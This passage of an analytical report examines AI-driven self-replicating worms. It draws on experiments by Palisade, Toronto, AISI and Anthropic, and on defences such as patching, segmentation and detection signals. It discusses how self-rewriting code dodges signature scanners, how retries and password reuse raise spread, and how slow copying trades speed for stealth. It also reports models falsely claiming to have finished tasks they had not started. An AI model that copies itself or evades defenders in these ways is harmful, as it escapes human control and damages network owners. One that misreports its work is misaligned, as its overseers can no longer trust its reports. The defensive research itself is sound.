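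Many more lines would survive if the program tested each new version before discarding the old one. Suppose the test catches nine in ten broken versions and never rejects a working one, and the program tries again whenever a version fails. Of every 1,000 rewrites, 950 work and pass, 45 are broken and fail, and five are broken but pass. A version that passes therefore has a 99.5 per cent chance of working (950 out of 955), and about 90 per cent of lines would survive 20 rewrites.

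Such a test would be hard to build. Recovered code has passed every test supplied and still behaved differently from the original, as described in the section on reverse engineering. A program can check that a new version starts, but it can't fully check whether that version spreads without releasing it, which defenders might notice. A version that works on one machine may also fail on the next.

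A worm can tolerate more failures than a single line of versions, because a failed copy does not destroy its parent. If each copy leaves two successors on average and rewriting breaks 5 per cent of them, 1.9 working successors remain and the population keeps growing. If each copy leaves only 1.04, the same error rate reduces that to 0.99 and the worm slowly dies out. Unreliable rewriting therefore does the most harm to a worm that is barely spreading, for example on a well-kept network. There, rewriting would have to prevent enough detections to make up for the copies it breaks.

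### What rewriting leaves visible

How well rewriting its own code helps malware avoid detection depends on what the defender looks for. A scanner that recognizes only one version of the code may miss a new one. Sharing signatures also becomes less useful, because a pattern taken from one infected machine may not match the copy on another. This gives a worm more time on networks that rely on signatures.

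But to spread, a worm has to contact other machines, gain access to them, transfer a copy and start it. An AI-driven worm may also have to move a model of many gigabytes or send a steady stream of requests to a machine that has one. The worm still has to do all this after rewriting its code, so Hutchins seems right about changes that affect only appearance.

His argument is weaker if the program also varies what it does. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could rework an attack so that an early behavioural detector classified it as normal activity. Malware's behaviour can also vary without such effort. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj and colleagues, 2021) examined 7.6 million recorded program runs on 5.4 million real computers and found that the same malware often behaved differently on different machines or at different times, so a detection rule based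 on one laboratory run may miss it elsewhere.

The Toronto worm already varied its attacks to suit each target, so a detection rule for one method of entry would have missed others. After getting in, the worm still had to copy and start itself, and a detector could look for that. The researchers installed no such software, so it is unknown whether a detector would have caught the worm.

A direct test would run a fixed program and a self-rewriting version of it against the same security products and compare how long each lasted. Neither the AV-Comparatives tests nor the Toronto experiment did this. There is good reason to expect rewriting to defeat signatures, but little evidence so far that it helps malware survive where defenders also monitor how programs behave.

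## Experiments in which AI-driven programs copied themselves between machines

A worm has to copy itself to spread, but it doesn't have to rewrite itself. For an AI-driven copy to work independently, it has to include the language model. In 2025 researchers mostly tested the steps in this process separately. In 2026 two teams, at Palisade Research and the University of Toronto, combined most or all of them on machines they controlled.

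### The parts tested separately

The AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in April 2025. They gave five leading models 86 tasks, in 20 groups, covering the four parts of replication, from obtaining resources to keeping access to new computers.

The models could rent cloud computers, write self-spreading programs, and copy parameters off a machine with simple security. They did badly at passing financial companies' identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but improving quickly.

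The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. These scores overstate how reliably the model succeeds, because a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time will solve a task about half the time. Some models lowered their scores by claiming to have finished tasks they had not started, and some by refusing to go on after noticing that they were in a simulation.

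In *RepliBench*, the post that introduced the tests, AISI concluded that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. One reason is that the chances of success multiply. A model that completes each of four parts 80 per cent of the time will complete all four in a row only 41 per cent of the time, even if nothing else goes wrong. Another reason is that each test begins from a clean state that the researchers prepared, while each step in a real sequence begins with whatever the previous one left behind, which often causes further failures.

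RepliBench is mostly designed around an AI system that pays for its computing power, so it has to earn money and pass identity checks. A worm needs to do neither, because it breaks into other people's computers. A model could therefore fail several RepliBench tasks and still be good enough to drive a worm.

The later rise from 5 to 60 per cent in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers only 11 of the 20 groups. The leading models of summer 2025 were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing themselves and keeping access, which matter more to a worm. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order and undetected. AISI had posted no newer self-replication results on its blog by late October 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to that year's models.

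### Palisade's chain of three copies

Palisade's experiment, published in May 2026, tested both breaking into a machine and copying to it. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues had reported in 2025 that an open-weight model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but that model already had access to the destination.

Palisade's targets were easy. Each was a web application with a single planted flaw, and anyone who got into the application could find login details for the machine it ran on. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely expose such details.

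The table gives the results for the first target. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Full control of the target | Working copy left there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |
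| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 97% | 81% |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, can run on a single graphics processor (GPU) and left a working copy in 16 of 48 runs. Because there were so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from 22 to 47 per cent.

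Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, but it was installing the largest of the Qwen models rather than itself, because Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters. If that copy had attacked another machine, Qwen would have directed the attack, and it managed only 19 per cent on this target. The Claude result is better evidence of what an open-weight model might do once one becomes as capable as Opus 4.6, which is how the researchers use it.

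Refusals greatly lowered the success rates of some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it left a working copy in only 7 per cent of all runs. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. Leaving refusals out of a threat assessment makes sense for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove their safety training, but there is less reason to do so for GPT-5.4, whose users can't remove it.

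In the experiment's best-known result, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to one in Finland, and then to one in India, breaking in through a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the start. The researchers had prepared all three targets and made the next target easy for each copy to find. The result shows that such a chain is possible, but one completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often others would succeed.

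For that, the best figures come from the largest Qwen model, which the researchers tested many times at each hop (each step from one machine to the next). Later hops started from a copy that had already worked. The model left a new working copy in 19 per cent of runs at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If the hops are independent and the program gets one try at each, the chance of completing all three is:

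0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

That is about 1 in 1,000. Qwen3.6-27B's chance would be about 1 in 27 if it kept its 33 per cent success rate at every hop, but the researchers measured that rate only on the first target.

These calculations assume one attempt per hop. If the larger model could make ten independent attempts at each hop, it would get past the first 88 per cent of the time, the second 61 per cent and the third 46 per cent, and would complete the chain about one time in four. A program that is almost certain to fail on a single pass can therefore become a real problem if nobody stops it from trying again.

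The rates fell because a smaller share of successful break-ins led to a working copy, down from 30 per cent at the first hop to 9 per cent at the second and 7 per cent at the third. The break-ins themselves succeeded more often, with the model gaining full control in 64 per cent of runs at the first hop, 94 per cent at the second and 96 per cent at the third. Since the targets differed from hop to hop, the results can't show whether copying declined because of the targets or because the later copies were worse.

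According to Air and colleagues, failures late in a run usually happened because the model filled its context window or a file transfer took too long. They don't regard these as limits of the model's ability. That seems right for slow transfers, which better engineering could fix. Losing track of a long task is harder to dismiss, because a worm would have to complete many long tasks.

### Toronto's week on 33 machines

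In June 2026, Guan and colleagues in Toronto published a test of spread through a whole network. They released their program 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. The machines included servers, workstations and small connected devices, and all had planted weaknesses.

| Stage reached | Average per run | Share of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
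| Machine exploited, with full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Running copy of the worm on the machine | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but the average of 23.1 machines is 70 per cent of the 33. They probably divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, which gives 73.8 per cent. Their figure for copies, 61.8 per cent, is based on all 33 machines. The error is small, but people who quote the study are likely to repeat it. The run that the researchers chose as representative was also better than average, with 27 machines compromised.

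The longest line of copies in a run averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, far slower than SQL Slammer. The number of captured machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed, whereas a classic worm spreads exponentially until it runs short of victims. All the copies shared a limited supply of computing power, which may explain some of this.

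The team published its work before peer review and restricts access to the program for safety reasons. Other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment, though the team plans to let some of them apply for access.

### How a program that usually fails can still spread

A single attempt by the Toronto worm to exploit a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time, so it failed more often than not. If tries are independent, the chance that three tries all fail is 0.56 multiplied by itself three times, or 18 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

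1 − 0.56³ ≈ 0.82

A worm that fails 56 per cent of the time would compromise 82 per cent of machines within three tries each. Copying was more reliable, and 88 per cent of exploited machines ended up with a running copy.

If 44 per cent of all attempts succeeded and the worm compromised an average of 23.1 machines per run, it made about 52 attempts per run, or 1.6 per machine, which is fewer than three. It had time to try again on most of the machines that survived the first attempt, and that was nearly enough to produce the reported result.

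Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some machines are harder to capture than others. Suppose attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time on half the machines in a network and 8 per cent of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 44 per cent, but three attempts at every machine would capture only 61 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent if attempts were independent. The easy machines are captured almost at once, so most of the later attempts go to machines on which they nearly always fail.

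In the Toronto experiment, the success rate rose from 44 per cent to between 52 and 55 when Guan and colleagues gave every machine equal weight, because each failure on a hard machine no longer counted separately. The rate also ranged from 34 to 72 per cent depending on the kind of weakness.

A second try also helps more with some failures than with others. Malformed code caused two-thirds of the failed exploits, and a model that makes such an error once may not repeat it. In another quarter of failures, the model searched for the right kind of flaw but could not find it on the machine. All the copies ran the same language model, so later copies may well have failed in the same way. A failed attack also sometimes left the target unresponsive, which made the next copy's attempt harder.

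Passwords also link the attempts, because every copy could use a password that one of them had found. An attack that had been hopeless then became easy, so successes come in bursts, and one poorly secured machine can expose several that are otherwise well secured.

On the three machines with recently disclosed flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent), above its average. For two of the three flaws, it had a document with published exploit instructions, and those two machines accounted for 28 of the 41 successes. So the worm mostly adapted other people's exploits, which is much easier than writing an exploit from a short advisory but still worrying for anyone who installs patches slowly.

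### How the tests were easier than a real attack

Neither experiment included active defenders, and the Toronto worm made no attempt to hide. A worm that visible would probably not have survived a week on a monitored network, but an attacker would have tried to hide it, so nobody knows whether the experiment overstates or understates how well such a worm would spread.

Neither program had to find a zero-day in well-maintained software. Palisade wrote its own applications, so nobody had published their flaws, but the flaws were of common types that careful developers avoid.

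Finding victims was easy too. Palisade's agent was given its target's address. Toronto's worm had to search its network for targets, but every machine could reach every other, and all of them were vulnerable. On a real network, it would waste time on machines it could not exploit. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm tried equally hard to break into all of them, its success rate per attempt would fall from 44 to 4.4 per cent. Capturing about 16 machines, which took the worm five days, would then take about seven weeks. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but neither team tested this on the open internet.

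### Whether the worm supplied its own computing power

The Toronto team describes its worm as self-sustaining because it is meant to run its language model on machines it has captured, but it did not do this in the 15 main runs. The team had 30 GPUs for the 15 simultaneous runs and pooled them to serve every copy of the worm. Five machines on the network were supposed to have GPUs but had none during these runs.

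The pool should not have changed how many machines the worm could eventually reach, since its copies could always fall back on computing power the attacker had captured earlier. But it may have made the worm spread faster. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with one suitable machine might have had to wait for its model to respond.

The team tested the missing step separately, on machines with real GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent), the worm installed the model, got it running and started a copy of itself that used it. When it only had to start a copy that relied on a model elsewhere, it succeeded 30 times. The worm had an administrator's login for each machine, so it did not have to break in. If it had needed to break in, and had succeeded at its usual rate of 44 per cent, it would have captured and used a GPU machine in about 30 per cent of attempts.

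Palisade's experiment is better evidence that an AI-driven program can supply its own computing power. Each copy in its longest chain ran its own model on the machine it had just taken over and used that model to attack the next machine. But this was a single line of three copies on easy targets. The Toronto experiment showed wide spread, but with computing power that the researchers supplied. No published experiment has shown a program spreading widely on computing power it took over itself.

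Stolen computing power may also matter less to an attacker's budget than the Toronto team suggests. Each run used two GPUs on average. Air and colleagues put the rent for one suitable processor at $1 to $2 an hour, so renting two for a week would cost about $340 to $670, which is little for a criminal who expects a ransom. The greater advantage of captured processors is that defenders can't disable every copy by shutting down one rented server.

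The number of GPUs a worm could capture is uncertain. From Nvidia's revenue and typical prices, Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs have shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory for their model. That total is a poor guide to how many a worm could reach, because these GPUs usually sit several to a machine and a few very large companies own many of them. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They expect the number of possible victims to grow as capable models get smaller, and they note that their two smaller Qwen3.6 models are small enough for the best consumer graphics cards, though they did not test them on such cards.

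Anthropic's research from October 2026 looked at much weaker hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, a small open-weight model got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from hobbyist boards to large servers. The researchers also connected 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run a somewhat larger model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

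If a worm like Toronto's made 300 requests to its model for each target, and each request needed 500 tokens of output, the 15 boxes would take more than four days to attack one machine. Those two figures are invented, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that each copy would take days. Even slow copying could eventually produce many copies. Kimwolf, the botnet on which Anthropic based its estimate of the possible spread, controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand television boxes, according to ETV Bharat.

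In Anthropic's test, the copying was directed by GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It was tested on eight simulated devices with an entrance deliberately left open, and completed the sequence on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. The model it installed on the devices was far smaller. Claude did something similar in the Palisade experiment, where it installed a weaker model that probably could not have carried on alone.

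### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, combines results from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill with results from AISI's simulated networks.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it scored below a model released seven months earlier that was not among the leaders even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. However, the networks are closer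 to what a worm has to do, so the longer estimates of the lag may be the better guide.

Open-weight models could also fall further behind closed ones. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not show whether open-weight models would match the sudden gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, did not match them when it appeared in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated company attack, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. On the browser flaws in ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

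Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A few months earlier, only closed models had completed that attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

AISI's estimate covers the strongest open-weight models, which are generally far too large for a single processor. Models that a worm could easily carry probably lag further behind, but the evidence is mixed. On Palisade's first target, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded as often as GPT-5.4, a leading closed model released in March 2026, although the two used different supporting software. In Anthropic's test, however, no model small enough for the devices could complete the task. Small models may therefore be close behind on short, simple attacks but much further behind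 on spreading from machine to machine.

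## What stops a self-spreading program on a defended network

Nobody tried to remove the programs in the Toronto and Palisade experiments. On a defended network, a copy can spread only until somebody finds it, so the worm's survival depends on how many new copies each one makes before then.

### The reproduction number

A worm's reproduction number is the average number of new machines each infected machine infects before somebody cleans it. The term comes from epidemiology, where it means the average number of people each infected person infects. This is the number of successors per copy from the first section, so the infection grows if the number is above one and dies out if it stays below one.

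A worm that spreads slowly can still keep growing if each infected device infects more than one other on average. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic expects an AI worm on cheap household devices to spread more slowly than some conventional malware, but to keep growing if it meets this condition.

The best open-weight model in Palisade's experiment left a working copy in 33 per cent of attempts. To produce at least one new copy on average before it is removed, a copy would have to try at least four suitable targets at that rate, or at least 17 at 6 per cent, the rate of Palisade's largest model on its third target.

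The reproduction number can be calculated from three factors that defenders can influence:

reproduction number = machines tried before removal × share that are suitable × success rate on suitable machines

Suppose each copy tries to infect two machines a day and defenders take 14 days to remove it, so that it tries 28 machines in total. If 30 per cent of those machines are suitable and 33 per cent of the attempts on suitable machines succeed, the reproduction number is about 2.8. The table shows how that number changes when defenders improve one or two of these factors.

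| Situation | Machines tried | Suitable | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28 | 30% | 2.8 |
| Removal after 4 days | 8 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Patching and better passwords | 28 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Segmentation leaves 9 machines in reach | 9 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Removal after 7 days and some patching | 14 | 20% | 0.9 |

Only the success rate was measured in an experiment, and the target was an easy one. The last row shows that two modest improvements can match one large one. The segmentation row assumes that the worm tries each machine once. If it kept retrying, it could eventually capture all the suitable machines in reach, an average of 2.7. Dividing a network therefore works better when defenders also remove copies quickly.

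A worm with a reproduction number below one can still do damage. If the number stays at 0.9, one infected machine leads to an average of ten infections, including itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). At 0.5 the total is two. Machines also differ widely from the average, since one that holds an administrator's password may lead to dozens of infections while most lead to none.

### Fewer weaknesses

Patching one flaw stops a worm that depends on it, but a worm that can use many flaws can try others. Suppose there are five common weaknesses, each present on 20 per cent of machines independently of the others. About 67 per cent of machines then have at least one. If every owner fixes the same weakness, a worm that can use only that one can't spread, but a worm that can use all five can still infect 59 per cent of machines. To halve the original 67 per cent, owners would have to reduce all five weaknesses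 from 20 to about 8 per cent of machines each.

Adaptation doesn't help a worm on a machine that has no weakness it can use. Defenders facing an adaptive worm therefore gain more from keeping their machines generally well maintained than from responding urgently to one flaw. Guan and colleagues also recommend installing less software on each machine, which leaves a worm fewer components to attack.

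Patching has limits even against human attackers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, attributes 32 per cent of them to exploits. Another 11 per cent began with voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch comes out, compared with five days after it in 2023. Even an organisation that installs every patch immediately needs other defences against flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists.

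### Stronger credentials

The Toronto worm repeatedly tried to log in to machines with credentials taken from others. Guan and colleagues found that these attacks were unreliable because they depended on whether the worm had already found the right password elsewhere. If every machine has a different password, capturing one doesn't give the worm access to the next. Making credentials expire quickly also limits how long stolen ones work.

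A language model makes stolen data more useful to a worm because it can recognise a password in a document or settings file that the worm's author never thought to search, but it can't make an expired password work. Guan and colleagues recommend zero-trust designs, in which machines check the requester's identity and permissions at every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. They did not test how far their worm would spread under such a design.

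### Network separation

Segmentation divides a network so that a captured machine can reach only the few others it needs. Guan and colleagues call their test network a worst case in this respect, because every machine could reach every other. Neither they nor Palisade compared a segmented network with an open one, so there is no measurement of how much segmentation would have slowed either program.

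An adaptive worm may find a connection that the network's owner has overlooked. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router let OpenAI's models reach systems that AISI had meant to protect behind other systems. But a worm needs a route to its target, and blocking that route works no matter how the worm generates its attacks.

The devices that separate networks are also targets. Kutscher reports that espionage groups attack routers and the appliances that give staff remote access, which often can't run normal monitoring software. An intruder who controls such a device can read passwords as they pass through it. Organisations that rely on separation therefore have to patch and watch these devices at least as carefully as ordinary computers.

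### Signals that defenders could watch for

Even a worm that generates a new attack for each target has to do some things that defenders can notice. Air and colleagues list network scanning, large file transfers, unusual GPU use and newly started model servers. The Toronto worm also regularly contacted other machines through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines it captured, and reused passwords across the network. Guan and colleagues warn that these behaviors come from a prototype that did not hide its activity, so a later worm might not share them.

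Most of these signals also have ordinary explanations:

| Signal | Possible ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| Scanning the network | Inventory or security software |
| Moving many gigabytes between machines | Backups, or staff copying an AI model |
| Heavy GPU use or a new model server | Staff running or testing a model |
| One login used on many machines | An administrator or maintenance software |
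| New login keys | Automated setup of machines |

A new model server would stand out at a dental practice, but not at a company whose engineers start several a day. Combining signals helps only if they don't share an innocent cause. An engineer who installs a model will usually cause both a large transfer and heavy GPU use, so seeing both is little more suspicious than seeing one. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if the same machine scanned its neighbours and tried one password on all of them.

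In Palisade's experiment, the largest model and its supporting files totaled about 119 gigabytes. The copies used several transfer methods and set up the model differently each time, so a detection rule that matches one exact sequence of commands would miss some copies. The size of the transfer is harder to disguise. Specialists interviewed by Live Science think that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious.

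Anthropic sees a trade-off between stealth and speed that helps defenders, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks, a 119-gigabyte model takes about 16 minutes to copy. Copying it at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice takes more than a day, so the program can make fewer copies before defenders remove it. However, the Toronto design lets most copies use a model on another machine, so a defender who looks only for large transfers would miss them.

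Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. That seems plausible for programs as noisy as these two, but nobody has run either on a monitored network.

### How long detection takes

In Mandiant's investigations, the median time before anyone noticed an intrusion rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got hired under false identities. The ten-day figure that Air and colleagues cite comes from an older edition of Mandiant's study.

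Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the increase to intruders who hide on devices at the edge of the network. In some cases that Kutscher describes, they stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time anyone noticed. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent the year before.

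These figures mostly describe human intruders, many of whom work quietly, so a noisy worm would probably be noticed sooner. Slow detection could still let a worm spread. Palisade's program took at most an hour to make a copy. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy that survives for 14 days can make 336 attempts. At a 33 per cent success rate, its reproduction number is above one even if only one machine in a hundred is suitable. If defenders remove each copy after one day, the reproduction number falls to about 0.08.

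The Toronto worm was much slower than WannaCry, taking about five days to reach half its network. That gives defenders more time, but still well under 14 days. Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink as models and processors improve.

### Isolation and rebuilding

When defenders find a copy of the worm, they can disconnect the infected machine from the network so that it can't infect others. They can then wipe the machine and reinstall everything from a clean source. This removes the worm however its code has changed, provided that the source is in fact clean and nothing survives in a part of the machine that reinstallation doesn't reach. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, malware on network appliances that routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up.

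Removing copies of a worm is much more effective once its way in is closed, because a missed copy can start the outbreak again. Suppose a worm has 200 copies and defenders remove 95 per cent of them. If its reproduction number is still 2, the remaining ten lead to 320 new infections in the fifth generation alone. If defenders have also lowered the number to 0.8, those ten cause about 40 more infections in total before the worm dies out.

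Air and colleagues argue that defenders would have to disable every copy of a self-replicating agent because there is no single off switch. On many networks, though, some copies matter more because their machines have the GPUs needed to run the model that plans the attacks. Only five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network were meant to have GPUs. Cutting off those five would leave the other copies without a model unless they could reach one elsewhere, for example with a stolen key to a commercial service.

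Rebuilding also requires intact backups. According to Kutscher, ransomware gangs now try to destroy them, along with the systems that manage logins and virtual machines. He advises keeping backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. This is as useful against an adaptive worm as against a human gang, because neither can delete backups it has no permission to change.

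### The Shai-Hulud worm

A worm called Shai-Hulud shows how these defences work in practice. It spreads through npm, an online library of ready-made software components called packages. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches their computer for credentials. If it finds one that lets the victim publish packages, it can publish infected versions of the victim's packages, and anyone who installs those may be infected too.

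The first outbreak came in September 2025. GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads with known signs of the worm. A second outbreak followed in November, and related worms continued to appear in 2026. ilsoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* counts 314 packages in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud.

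In August 2026 a variant called ChainDrop infected some very popular npm packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, reports more than 1,300. Both figures count packages, not infected computers. Two billion is the number of times people and automated systems normally download the packages each month, and most of those downloads would not have included an infected version.

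Fast removal can greatly reduce how many times an infected package is downloaded. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an infected package, published on 8 October 2026, that researchers linked to Shai-Hulud. They detected it after about 11 minutes, and it was soon removed and replaced with a clean version. At its average rate of about 12,000 downloads a week, the package would be downloaded about 13 times in 11 minutes and 24,000 times in 14 days.

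This is easier than removing a worm from a company network because every infected package has to pass through npm. Deleting a package there prevents new downloads but doesn't clean computers that already have it. The October malware could also wipe a victim's files in some circumstances if somebody cancelled a stolen GitHub credential, so responders have to make sure the malware is no longer running before they cancel the credential.

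Clean-up can fail even when nothing is wiped. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a separate credential-theft campaign from November 2026, which ran its malware in more than 1,800 code repositories. The attacker used stolen credentials to change the settings of victims' cloud accounts. Some of these changes let the attacker back in even after the owner has replaced every password and key, so the owner has to find and remove each change.

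The total cost of Shai-Hulud is hard to establish because much of it is staff time spent checking computers and replacing credentials. In December 2025, thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency app. The company said credentials exposed in the November Shai-Hulud outbreak had probably made the theft possible.

Shai-Hulud did not need a reasoning model to spread, because an ordinary script can search for credentials, list the packages a victim can publish and republish them. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks thought that whoever wrote the first version had probably used a language model for part of the code, but the worm ran like any other program. It did not need much new code either. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a payload researchers had already documented reappeared in four npm releases in September 2026, after 111 days, and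 got past npm's malware scanning.

npm has also made stolen credentials less useful. Under its Trusted Publishing scheme, a developer doesn't have to keep a permanent publishing key that malware could steal. Instead, npm issues a credential for each release, and it expires within minutes. The scheme had a flaw of its own, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). npm identified a project by its name, so an attacker could register a name that the owner had abandoned and publish in the owner's place. GitHub announced a fix in October 2026. It isn't known whether anyone exploited the flaw.

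No AI-driven worm appears to have been publicly confirmed outside a laboratory by mid-November 2026. The experts interviewed for Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published on 31 October, still discussed self-replicating models as a future threat. One of them, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, helped study Mirai, a 2016 botnet made of routers and cameras. He notes that Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but people had to do extra work for each new kind. He expects AI to take over some of that work and change the economics of attacks, but does not think Anthropic has demonstrated this convincingly. In an AFP report carried by ETV Bharat, Varun Chandrasekaran said that people using AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI systems acting alone.

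### Automated patching

AI might help most by removing weaknesses before a worm arrives. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched 68 per cent of the planted flaws and supplied patches for 11 of the 18 real ones they found. According to DARPA, producing a patch took 45 minutes on average, and the average task cost about $152, far less than an expert would charge for the same work.

Google's systems have found and fixed flaws outside contests. In July 2025 the company said that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to exploit. That October it said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers checked every fix before submitting it, so the pace still depended partly on how fast people could review code. Google reported these results itself in 2025,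 and today's models may do better.

However, a patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it. In the Verizon study mentioned earlier, installation took a median of 32 days for exploited flaws in equipment at the edge of company networks. If a software maker used AI to cut the time to write a patch from 30 days to one, but customers still took 32 days to install it, the total would fall from 62 days to 33. Attackers could also study the patch during those 32 days.

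Guan and colleagues therefore also want more automation in checking and installing patches. A tool that could reliably predict whether an update would break something would shorten the delay before installation. It would do little for cheap devices whose makers no longer issue updates. Owners have to replace those devices or isolate them from important systems.

### How developers and governments track the risk

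AI developers used to give self-replication more prominence in their rules for when a model needs extra safeguards. Air and colleagues (May 2026) trace the change at two companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint", which does not by itself require those safeguards. Anthropic dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0, from 2026.

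The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, made a similar change. It moved autonomous replication from the abilities OpenAI tracks for release decisions to a research category. Air and colleagues conclude that replication no longer determines whether OpenAI may release a model. Hacking ability remained a tracked category, so a model that was good at breaking into systems, as a worm must, could still face restrictions.

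Both companies still study the subject, as Anthropic's October research shows. But studying an ability is a weaker commitment than promising to add safeguards once a model has it. The change also seems poorly timed, since the first experiments to combine hacking with self-replication appeared the same year Anthropic dropped its threshold.

Even strict frameworks would cover only part of the risk, because they apply to a company's own models. The models that copied themselves in the Palisade experiment were open-weight ones from the Chinese company Alibaba. Governments can test such models whether or not the developer agrees, as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 did. AISI tests for self-replication partly because it considers this a possible step towards AI systems escaping human control. In Canada, the Toronto team briefed several government bodies before publishing its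 results.

In Anthropic's simplified trials, only GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process of replication. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.
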